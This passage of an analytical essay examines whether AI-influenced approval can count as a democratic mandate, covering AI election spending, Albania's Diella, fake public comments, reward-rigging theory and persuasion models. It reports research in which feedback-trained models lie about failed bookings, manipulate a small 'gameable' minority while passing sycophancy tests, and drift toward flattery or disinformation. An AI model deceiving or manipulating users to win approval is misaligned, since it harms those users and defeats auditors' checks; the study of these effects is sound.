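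Even the winners didn't reliably do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. But the donors may not need loyalty, because most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which makes stopping a bill much easier than passing one. A legislator who fears an $8 million campaign against him may avoid the subject, and a count of races won would not include that effect.

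After the vote, Miller and colleagues found members of Congress who took their victories as a mandate to act against the technology companies. These members have some support from exit polling, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But people tend to agree that a subject matters when a pollster names it, and in June a technology lobbyist had told Fortune that he doubted AI was a top priority for voters. Some of the new members also won with help from AI money, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws and had support from Public First. If Congress passes strict rules, an AI company will have helped to elect some of the people who voted for those rules.

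### An AI system that argued for its own appointment

In Albania, an AI system argued in parliament for its own position as "minister" for public procurement. Prime Minister Edi Rama had given the system, Diella, that title in September 2025, and he said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously answered questions on the government's online services portal. The state agency that runs the portal built Diella with help from Microsoft.

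On 18 September parliament debated the programme of Rama's new government, and screens in the chamber showed a speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Responding to the opposition's complaint that the appointment was unconstitutional, the avatar said that the constitution refers to institutions that serve the people, not to flesh and blood, that the real danger to constitutions had always come from inhumane decisions by people in power, and that Diella was there to help people, not replace them. Opposition members protested loudly and refused to take part in the vote. The programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

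The speech came from the government that was asking for the vote, whether officials wrote it or a language model produced it on their instructions. When a candidate promises "I am not here to replace people," voters can hold the candidate to it, but only Rama could keep or break Diella's promise. The president's decree had made him personally responsible for setting Diella up and running it. The AI avatar let him argue for extending his own powers in a voice that seemed to belong to somebody else, much as Rousseau's lawgiver attributed his laws to the gods.

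The speech probably changed no votes, because members divided by party. The Albanian public did not vote on Diella either, since it was appointed four months after the general election. Diella therefore hardly had a full public mandate, and it had no chance to sway a public vote on its own authority. Rama has since announced plans for 83 more assistants, one for each member of his party in parliament, to record debates and suggest replies to opponents. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors investigating suspected manipulation of tenders had the director of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest. The manipulation is only suspected, but whoever controls a system of this kind can also control what it decides.

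### Why faking support can be cheaper

In Kunievsky's model, the elite has to change what people think because a majority has to agree. Many authorizations don't require this. Officials running a public consultation see only the comments that arrive, so anyone who can produce comments can appear to have public support without changing what people think.

Suppose the region holds a consultation on its AI administrator instead of a referendum, and 2,000 residents write in. If they divide as the voters did, 920 are in favour and 1,080 are against. The vendor could create a majority in favour by inventing 161 residents, whereas in the referendum it had to persuade 4,001 real ones. Each additional fake comment also costs no more than the last, while each additional real resident is likely to be harder to persuade. Real converts can change their minds before the deadline or talk to their neighbours,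 which fake supporters can't.

The best-documented case did not rely on AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on a plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some online traffic over the rest. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General's office concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

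Broadband companies had paid for a campaign to collect support for repeal. It spent $4.2 million and produced about 8.5 million of these comments, or roughly 50 cents each. At that price, the region's vendor could buy its majority for about $80. The campaign's contractors were supposed to find real people, often by offering them gift cards or prizes, but several made up the responses or reused names from old marketing lists. The investigators did not find that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. This matters for holding operators responsible, because a company can receive fake support whether or not it ordered the campaign in good faith.

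On the other side, a 19-year-old college student submitted more than 7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that generated names and addresses. The commission went ahead with the repeal it had proposed at the start, so the fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, but they made it much harder to tell what the public had asked for.

Researchers could still find out what real commenters thought, because most of the fakes used template text. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford University, set aside the duplicates and form letters and found that 99.7 percent of the roughly 800,000 remaining comments opposed the repeal. His method assumed that uniquely worded comments came from real people. A language model can word each of 8 million comments differently, so that assumption no longer holds.

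### AI-assisted comments in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for much of Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that many had come through a commercial platform that uses AI to help campaigns generate messages to officials. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three replied that they had not sent one.

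Three replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some people forget what they have clicked on, and most of the comments may have come from residents who wanted to keep their gas heaters. But the decision would have changed if two members had voted the other way, and when it voted, the board had no quick way to tell which comments were genuine.

A pile like this contains at least three kinds of comment. A resident may write her own letter with a chatbot's help, she may approve a letter that a campaign's software wrote for her, or somebody may send a letter in her name without her permission. Only the last is fake support. The second is harder to judge. She did agree to the letter, but 20,000 differently worded letters suggest more independent thought than 20,000 signatures on one petition, so an official reading them will probably overestimate how many people thought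 about furnaces for themselves.

Officials who grow suspicious may make the mistake of ignoring everything that sounds machine-written. That would exclude residents who write poorly or in a second language, who may benefit most from a chatbot's help.

### Coordinated accounts and petitions

Fake social media accounts can make an operator's authority look popular to officials and journalists while also persuading ordinary users, who take the accounts for neighbours and see their apparent agreement as a reason to agree. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* that groups of AI agents could run thousands of lasting identities, join existing communities, adapt their messages to the replies they get and create what looks like a consensus. Accounts with their own histories and styles would not give themselves away as older networks of fake accounts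 did, by posting the same text at the same time.

Most of this is a forecast and has not been documented in an election. There is better evidence for less ambitious versions. *Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes more than a thousand Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting dubious cryptocurrency sites. The researchers found the network because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals, in which it identified itself as an AI language model. A more careful operator would have deleted those posts, so the number of networks researchers have caught doesn't show how many exist.

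Petitions are harder to fake where officials check each signature. In Switzerland, 50,000 valid signatures within 100 days force a national vote on a new law, and local authorities compare the signatures with the electoral register. Even so, Swiss prosecutors began investigating in 2024 after reports that paid collectors had forged signatures. An operator could more safely use AI for the legal parts of the work, such as drafting the proposal, identifying likely signers and writing to each of them. It could then put its own authorization on the ballot with signatures from 50,000 real citizens, having chosen both the question and the timing.

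## Why a system trained on approval would influence the people who approve

A system can come to influence its own approval without anybody planning it, unlike an operator that deliberately picks the question and date of its own referendum. This can happen because developers train the system to score well on how much it satisfies people. It can raise that score by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to supply.

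Suppose the AI administrator in the invented region earns a point for every patient who calls the wait for a knee operation acceptable. It could cut the wait from twelve weeks to eight, which takes surgeons and money, or it could send each patient a friendly message about how twelve weeks leaves time to prepare. If the message works, the score rises just as much. Bernard Williams would have discounted acceptance produced this way, but the score still includes it in full.

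The problem is worst when a system acts on people while it is still learning what they want, because its actions then help set the standard it has to meet.

### Learning a goal while pursuing it

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyzed this situation mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent (a system that takes actions and observes the results) that has to learn its goal, for example by asking people, and also earns points for achieving it.

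- A history, h, is everything that happens from start to finish: each action the agent takes and each observation it gets back.
- A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions.
- An environment, μ, is one way the world might be. It determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent starts with a probability for every possible environment, and ξ stands for this set of starting beliefs.
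- A reward function, R, gives every history a number of points. Each reward function represents one goal that people might turn out to have.
- A learning process, ρ, is a rule for getting from a history to a goal. It gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right goal if h is what happened.

A referendum is a learning process in this sense. Its rule is that the public wants the proposal if more people mark Yes than No.

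A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right goal is a fact about the world that the agent can only discover. Formally, there has to be some rule η that gives the probability of each goal in each environment, such that for every R and every h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

Σ_μ sums over all possible environments. The last term is the probability that μ is the real environment, given the prior beliefs ξ and the history h. The history therefore affects the goal only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

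Unriggable is a weaker property, which concerns averages. A history may leave several goals possible, and e(h) is their average, weighted by probability: e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R. The next step is to average this over all the histories that a policy might lead to:

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) × e(h)

A process for learning a reward function is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same for every policy the agent might follow, both at the start and from any later point. If the agent can change that expectation by choosing a different policy, the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the agent may still be able to influence an unriggable one.

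### Choosing whom to ask

The paper's main example is a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and the first answer is final. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows beforehand | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The process is |
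|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Their shared answer | Their shared answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, regardless of the other | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree on a career for the child, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. When the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, and learns nothing. In a third, intermediate case, the child can't change the odds of each career by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, so no fact about the family fixes the answer in advance.

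Now suppose that the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child ends up in. Asking her is then worse than asking the father by both standards, giving 9 points rather than 10 by the banker's and 0 rather than 1 by the doctor's. Yet a child who maximises points still asks her, because her answer makes the banker's standard the one that counts, and 9 is more than the 1 point available after the father's answer. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that any riggable process would lead to it if the goals were suitably relabelled.

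For a mandate, choosing the parent corresponds to choosing the electorate. Suppose the region's vendor would earn 10 from a system that moves money freely and 1 from a system that has to ask each time. It has promised to provide whichever the public prefers. Regular users of its assistant prefer the first system, but residents as a whole prefer the second. The vendor can therefore decide the result by choosing which group to consult. It would pay for a slow, expensive consultation of its users even if the delay made the service worse under either system.

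Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple software agents on a small grid, where they could walk to a parent, to some money (worth 10 points if the goal was to be a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 point if the goal was to be a doctor). Each step lost them 0.1 points. When the mother was certain to say banker, the best route was straight to the money, which earned 9.9 points. The agents instead walked to the mother first and then back to the money, which earned 9.5, because the banker's goal counted only after she had said so. Governments sometimes hold consultations for a similar reason, when the answer is already known but they may not act until someone has given it.

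When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agents asked neither of them. Until a parent answered, the rules treated the two goals as equally likely, so going for the money had a nominal value of 4.9. Judged by the goal that either parent would have stated, it was worth −0.1. An operator would do the equivalent if it avoided a vote it expected to lose and carried on under an old, vague permission.

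### Reversing the result without changing the odds

A process can be unsafe even if it is unriggable, meaning that the agent can't make any outcome more likely. In the paper's chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to try to win with its own colour. Before the toss, the agent may swap the goals, so that it earns its point when black wins if it plays white, and when white wins if it plays black. The goal is "white wins" half the time and "black wins" half the time, with or without the swap. But after the swap, the agent earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning, so an agent that maximises its score always swaps.

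A change in a question's wording could reverse a mandate. Suppose the region's voters decide every year whether the AI system should concentrate on hospitals or housing, and each year one of them is in trouble, hospitals as often as housing. When asked "Which service needs more help?", voters name the one in trouble, which is hard to fix. When asked "Which service works best for you?", they name the other one. If the system takes that second answer as its priority, it always gets the easy job. An auditor who counted the results over twenty years would find hospitals and housing chosen about equally often, as they should be, even though every result was the reverse of what voters wanted.

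So a test of averages can't establish that a mandate is independent. Armstrong and colleagues do prove that every unriggable process has the same expected goals as some uninfluenceable one, provided the range of possible environments is wide enough. But the equivalent process may contain odd goals that nobody stated. In the parent example, one such goal is one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's.

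### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues then describe three instructions to an agent, each about an envelope that contains its goal.

1. Pursue the goal that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change what is already there.
2. Pursue the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour's time. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the goal itself.
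3. Pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. This is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write its own note, but the note contains no information about what would otherwise have been there.

In a mandate, the envelopes correspond to when the vote is held. A vote held before the vendor's assistant said anything about the proposal is like the envelope from an hour ago. The vendor can't have influenced it, but voters may have known little about the proposal then, and their views may since have changed for good reasons. A vote next spring is like the envelope that is still empty. That vote is most open to the vendor's influence if the vendor picks the date, because most of the effect of a persuasive AI conversation wears off within months, and the vendor would want the vote held before then. The remaining envelope corresponds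 to a counterfactual mandate, the decision the public would have made if the authorized party had not tried to influence it.

The paper gives a general method for turning any learning process into one of this kind. Somebody picks a default policy, π, such as leaving the agent switched off. The probability of each goal in an environment μ is then whatever the original process would have concluded under that policy:

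P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

Here η_π is the rule η that results from the default policy. The formula does not include the agent's actual behaviour, so the agent gains nothing by steering the answer. On the grid, this method removed the pointless trips and the refusal to ask.

Apart from the practical difficulty of estimating a vote that never took place, the method has two weaknesses as a model for mandates. The first is that its result depends on the default. In the grid experiments the default was to walk to the mother, so her answer became the correct one by definition. If the researchers had made the father the default, the "correct" career would have been different whenever the parents disagreed. Newey raises this objection to counterfactual tests of consent.

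The other weakness is that a system may influence people even if it gains nothing by doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that removing an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, which can still occur by accident. They think it is often better not to forbid it, because a system with an incentive to *preserve* people's opinions would have a reason to shield them from good arguments.

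### Mandates that people can revise

Armstrong and colleagues end by remarking that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable", which is a problem for democracies. An agent can influence the people who have the power to change its goal, either to keep a goal it does well under or to get one it would do better under. To rule this out, its designers would have to settle nearly everything rigorously in advance.

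Voters can withdraw a democratic mandate. They can throw out a government, repeal a law or hold another referendum, and this is their main protection against a bad decision. By the definition above, such a mandate is almost certainly riggable, since whoever holds it can influence the voters before they next decide. A mandate that nobody can withdraw avoids this problem, but it still binds people after they change their minds.

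*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that both options go wrong when a system can change what people want. In one example, a system decides at every step whether to show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob normally rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100.

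The system's score at each step could depend on how Bob feels at that step, like a mandate that voters renew at every election. The first conspiracy theory would then lower the score by 100 points and every later one would raise it by 100, so over any period longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. If the score instead depends on what Bob wanted at the start, like a founding vote that nobody can revisit, the system leaves him alone. But if he already believed in conspiracies at the start, it would keep feeding them to him forever, even though he might otherwise have come to his senses. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

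They compared eight ways of deciding whose wishes should count as a person changes, and found that every one either encouraged bad influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also found that the numbers alone can't be used to distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. A child who hates piano lessons and later loves them could have exactly the same numbers as Bob. This fits what constructivists say about representation, since an organiser and a propagandist may change opinions by the same amount.

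A riggable process isn't necessarily rigged, however. A revisable mandate gives its holder a chance to influence the revision, and how much depends on what the holder controls. If the region, rather than the vendor, fixed the electorate, wording and date of a second referendum before holding the first, the vendor could influence the result only through persuasion and fake support. The process would still be riggable under the mathematical definition, as all elections are.

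### Incentives that stay hidden until training changes

This reasoning assumes an agent that finds the best way to maximise its score, which real systems may never do. Krueger and colleagues therefore ask separately whether influencing people would raise the score, whether a given training method would lead a system to learn this, and whether the system actually influences people. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't pick it up.

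They tested this with a simple game in which a learner repeatedly plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A learner scored only on the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary training produced learners that almost never did. They then trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. Many learners now cooperated. The scoring rule was the same, but the learners that scored well at selection tended to be those that had already improved their own situation by cooperating in earlier rounds.

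A toy news recommender gave a similar result. Showing a simulated user an article on a topic increased the user's interest in that topic, and users came less often if they disliked what they saw. With selection, the recommenders learned to predict clicks sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, so the weaker ones apparently couldn't exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit such a drift, but not how easily real readers' interests move.

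They also tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment so that none stayed long enough to benefit from its own earlier influence. This remedy worked in the simple games but failed in the recommender.

Chatbot companies also select among versions of their systems. They commonly run A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions, and keep the version with the better results. Even if training rewarded each version only for its next reply, a version that makes its users easier to please on Monday gets better results from them by Friday, so the company keeps it. This can happen without anyone at the company thinking about influence.

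### Training on users' thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained to be safe. The researchers retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

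The simulated users were imperfect raters. Some liked hearing that their bad habits were fine, and others couldn't see what the model did behind the scenes. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to exploit these flaws. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, because admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down. On political questions, it guessed the user's position and agreed strongly, however extreme it was.

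Agreeing with people doesn't change their minds, so the experiment closest to the problem of mandates used simulated users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It had changed what the simulated users did in order to get better ratings from them afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this particular set-up is unrealistic.

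The researchers' finding about minorities is more worrying for auditors. In a therapy setting, they made only 2 percent of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves, encouraged their harmful habits and gave everybody else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Influencing 2 percent of voters may be enough to change the result of a close referendum.

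The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which would mislead an auditor relying on them. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the retrained model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, a tactic they could not easily have objected to.

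Williams and colleagues argue that ratings from paid reviewers are somewhat safer than ratings from users, because the model usually knows nothing about the reviewer and can use only tricks that work on reviewers in general. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on real reviewers' ratings taught models to make wrong answers convincing. The Williams study had no human users, and its models are small by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues expected training over longer conversations to produce more manipulation, but they found no significant increase with up to ten exchanges, which they attribute to unstable training.

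### Results from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account in May, *Expanding on sycophancy*, listed several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened its main training signal.

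This is better evidence than a simulation because it involves real ratings and a widely used product, but it comes from a company's own early assessment, in which the company did not attribute the flattery to any single cause. The evidence is also limited to flattery, and nobody showed that the update changed users' opinions on any particular subject.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce flattery that people regret the next day. But Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a system scored on people's current feelings over a long enough period always has some incentive to change those feelings. Shortening the period removes some of these incentives but can create others.

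Votes can also serve as the training signal. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write campaign messages for candidates, using the candidates' real biographies. Twenty simulated voters chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. Across two training methods, the retrained models beat their original versions, scoring 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points above an even split. According to a separate model that checked the messages, the share containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to about 7 percent for one model and from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for the other, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Populist rhetoric also increased.

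These changes are modest, though the study's abstract makes them look larger by reporting relative increases. It also pairs one model's gain in votes, the biggest in the study, with a rise in disinformation from the other model. The voters were simulated too. El and Zou tested only their sales messages on people, who preferred the retrained model's product descriptions in 56 percent of 925 choices. Still, disinformation rose along with votes even though nobody rewarded either model for lying. Similarly, Hackenburg's team found in 2025 that training for persuasiveness tended to make models less accurate.

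The largest experiment on real users was for entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to be engaging. Seven of the eight versions that reached the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, and one of them raised engagement depth by 19.4 percent. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and preachy replies became rarer.

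Meta trained its models partly against a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. The reward model built from user conversations predicted that version 12 would beat its rival more than 70 percent of the time, but real engagement fell. Training had produced replies that the reward model scored highly but people didn't like, including replies with a great many emojis. Meta now treats predicted win rates above 65 percent as a warning. Nie and colleagues also consider users' reactions too noisy to be the main training signal. They relied mostly on trained reviewers and used predicted thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

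The A/B test caught version 12 because engagement dropped. It would not have caught a version that raised engagement by changing what people cared about, since higher engagement counted as success. Meta measured how much people used the characters but had no measure of whether users' tastes or beliefs had changed.

Approval can also carry influence from users to the model. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated ratings, one from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and the other from one of 90 percent Republicans. They then asked both models 160 survey questions that were not used in training and on which the parties disagree. Across three families of models, the two copies gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of the questions, and in every run each leaned on average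 towards its own audience. In one family, the lean persisted on whole subjects left out of training.

People already choose chatbots partly by politics. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when correct answers earned them money, and 71 percent of participants returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues then simulated both effects with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models could grow because each model attracted a different audience and learned from it, but only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to ratings.

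They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether users would notice and follow the differences that such training creates. The 90 to 10 split is also deliberately extreme. But the experiments bear on who the electorate is. If the vendor trains its assistant on ratings from its own users, the assistant's opinions about the region's proposal come to reflect those users, and people who never use it have no say in them. The assistant then gives these opinions as advice to half of the voters.

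The researchers tested a remedy in a small trial with a single model family. When they replaced each audience's ratings with ratings from the whole population, the copies disagreed on 3.8 percent of questions, down from 31.9 percent. They point out that someone then has to decide whose opinions to include and how much weight to give each one, a political decision that companies currently make by themselves.

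### Whether a system would seek authority for itself

None of these experiments tested whether a model would seek a mandate without being told to. El and Zou's models won votes for candidates the researchers assigned. Meta's characters kept people chatting, and the models that Marcus Williams's team trained influenced one simulated user at a time. The test on Claude Opus 3 that Bengio and colleagues describe began with an order to defend a goal at all costs.

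Training on approval could lead a system to seek authority over hospitals and housing if the training rewards approval over months or years. Such authority would help the system earn approval later, because it could then do more for people and control more of what they hear. Training that rewards a single reply, or even a week of engagement, gives a system little reason to seek authority, apart from any incentive that selection between versions introduces unnoticed. Over such short periods, an unplanned drift towards reassuring answers is more likely.

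The region could accidentally create a training signal that covers a whole year of the system's conduct, including everything it told residents about itself. This would happen if the region renewed the administrator's mandate by a yearly vote and the vendor trained each new version on whatever preceded a good result. The experiments above had no such signal, and the vendor could avoid creating one by keeping election results out of its training data.

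## Conditions an independent mandate might have to meet

The vendor would have one less incentive to influence voters if election results were kept out of its training data. It could still campaign, publish and answer questions, and the region would have to decide how much of this it could do before a mandate no longer counted. An independence condition is a requirement about how people formed their opinions, which a mandate must meet to count. Williams's principle about acceptance produced by power is one such condition, but it doesn't cover the region's first vote. Six other candidates do, but each gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

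### Silence from the party that would hold power

The strictest condition is that the party receiving the mandate did nothing to influence the opinions behind it. In the region concerned, the vendor's assistant would decline to discuss the proposal, and the vendor would not advertise or publish pages about it. An assistant that favours its maker would break this rule, and so would one that training had accidentally made reassuring. Because any influence would count, nobody would have to argue about whether a particular answer was manipulative.

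But the condition would also void the mandate of every elected government. Governments publish the costs of their proposals, and ministers argue for them. If candidates said nothing before an election, voters could not judge them. Good conduct influences opinion too. If a council wins re-election because voters are pleased that it repaired the bus service, its own actions produced their approval.

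Voters also often depend on the interested party for facts. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) points out that jurors have to rely on the prosecutor's investigation, legislators on reports from the executive, and shareholders on reports that the chief executive commissioned. The region's vendor may be the only party that knows how its system would choose between a hospital ward and a housing estate. If it stays silent, people will vote without knowing how the system makes such choices.

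The best reply separates disclosure from persuasion. The vendor would give an independent body whatever documents and test results it asked for, and that body would inform the voters. Conduct wouldn't count as influence, because better buses change what there is to approve of, whereas an advertisement changes only how people see it. This exempts the council that improves its buses, but not ministers who argue for their own bills. One could exempt the ministers on the grounds that their opponents hear the arguments and can answer them. That is probably true, but then the opponents' replies are protecting the voters, as constructivists would expect, and the ministers don't need to stay silent.

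### The same result without the influence

A more lenient condition lets the vendor speak as long as the vote matches the counterfactual mandate, meaning the result there would have been if the vendor had stayed silent. Suppose 70 percent of the region supported the proposal in spring, before anyone campaigned, and 72 percent voted Yes in autumn, after the assistant had praised it for six weeks. A rule of silence would void that vote. This condition lets it stand, which seems right, since the praise didn't change the outcome.

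A close vote is harder to judge, because the result without the vendor's campaign depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose the proposal passes with 53 percent. If nobody had said anything, support might have stayed at 46 percent. If the region's auditor had sent every household an accurate leaflet, some opponents might have learned that the system can't close a ward, and 52 percent might have voted Yes. If the opponents had campaigned unanswered, support might have fallen to 41 percent. Any of these could have been the result without the vendor's influence, but the proposal passes only in the second case. The method that Armstrong and colleagues propose for computers similarly depends on the default that somebody picks.

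A vote can also meet the condition when it should fail. Suppose the vendor falsely claims that its system has run another region for five years, and its trade association was ready to spread the same lie if the vendor did not. The result would have been the same without the vendor's lie, so the mandate meets the condition, although it rests on a lie either way.

A defender of this condition can fix the comparison in advance and justify it. An accurate, neutral source is the best choice, because a comparison with silence tests what uninformed voters would do, and a comparison with an unanswered rival campaign tests what voters who had heard only one side would do. But the condition doesn't supply a standard of neutrality, and whoever writes the auditor's leaflet gains influence. A more cautious version would require the result to hold under every reasonable comparison. The 72 percent vote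 would pass and the 53 percent vote would fail. Few close referendums could then authorize anything, which seems too strict for a parking scheme but may be about right for a power that is hard to take back.

### Only true and non-manipulative statements

Another approach is to let the vendor speak but require that its statements be true and that it not manipulate anyone. This rules out the lie about the other region and an assistant that reassures people with invented savings.

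*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much an interested party can achieve without saying anything false. In its example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the outcome honestly to a judge. Kamenica (2019) defines this kind of persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand how the information was produced and respond rationally.

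The same numbers fit a vote. Voters think a plan has a 30 percent chance of being good, and they will approve it if they come to think the chance is at least 50 percent. The vendor may run any test it likes, but it has to publish both the design and the result. It chooses a test that always passes a good plan and passes a bad one three times in seven. The chance of a pass is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

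and the chance that a plan which passed is good is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

So the plan passes 60 percent of the time, and a pass raises voters' belief to exactly the 50 percent they require. A more lenient test would leave their belief below 50 percent even after a pass, so they would reject every plan, while a stricter test would pass fewer plans. The vendor loses nothing when a plan fails, because voters would have rejected it without a test.

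The table follows 100 such plans, 30 of them good, under different tests.

| | No test | The vendor's test | A test that is always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans approved | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Bad plans approved | 0 of 70 | 30 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Right decisions | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Voters decide correctly just as often with the vendor's test as with none, so only the vendor benefits from it. The table also shows how much a counterfactual mandate depends on what the vendor's test is compared with. If the alternative is no test, all 60 approvals depend on the vendor's test. If the alternative is a perfect test, the 30 good plans would have won anyway, and only the approvals of the 30 bad plans depend on the vendor's test.

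The example assumes that voters know the test's design. If they thought only good plans could pass, the vendor could deceive them by passing all 100 and win every vote. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing cases where rules enforce it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the main medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling anybody. The vendor could even withhold some results without changing the outcome, provided voters knew which test it had run and could verify whatever it did report.

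An AI assistant does not fit this assumption well. Its equivalent of a test design is whatever determines which true facts it mentions to whom. To interpret those facts correctly, a voter would have to know what the assistant would have told her if the plan had been bad, but she sees only one answer and has no way of knowing.

### How different groups of voters can all lose

A vendor can do still better when voters want different things. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, who could be three towns in the region. The AI system will favour one town, but nobody knows which, and each is equally likely. The favoured town gains 1.1 and each of the others loses 1. A town's average outcome is therefore (1.1 − 1 − 1) / 3, or −0.3, so all three oppose the plan. If they knew which town would gain, the other two would still vote it down.

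The vendor instead commissions a study that truthfully names one town that will not be favoured. Each of the other two towns now has an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, an average gain of 0.05, so both vote Yes. The plan passes by two to one whichever town the study names. Every town is worse off on average than without the study, since it gets −0.3 where rejection would have given it 0.

Alonso and Câmara prove that if a simple majority decides and would otherwise have rejected the proposal, the test that best serves the politician never leaves a majority of voters better off on average than no test would. It can leave a majority strictly worse off, even when all the voters would have agreed if they had known the truth.

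A different voting rule can help prevent this, though a rule about honesty can't. If the proposal needed all three towns, no study could persuade them all and the vendor would have to give up. A supermajority can also force the vendor to run a better test. Suppose 60 percent of voters will approve a plan they think has a 50 percent chance of being good, while the other 40 percent want a 75 percent chance. Under simple majority rule, the vendor needs only the first group and uses the lenient test above. If a plan needs a two-thirds majority, the vendor has to satisfy the sceptics too. Its best test then passes only one in seven bad plans. Of every 100 plans, 40 are approved and 30 of those are good. The number of right decisions rises from 70 to 90, so even the easily satisfied voters gain from giving the sceptics a veto.

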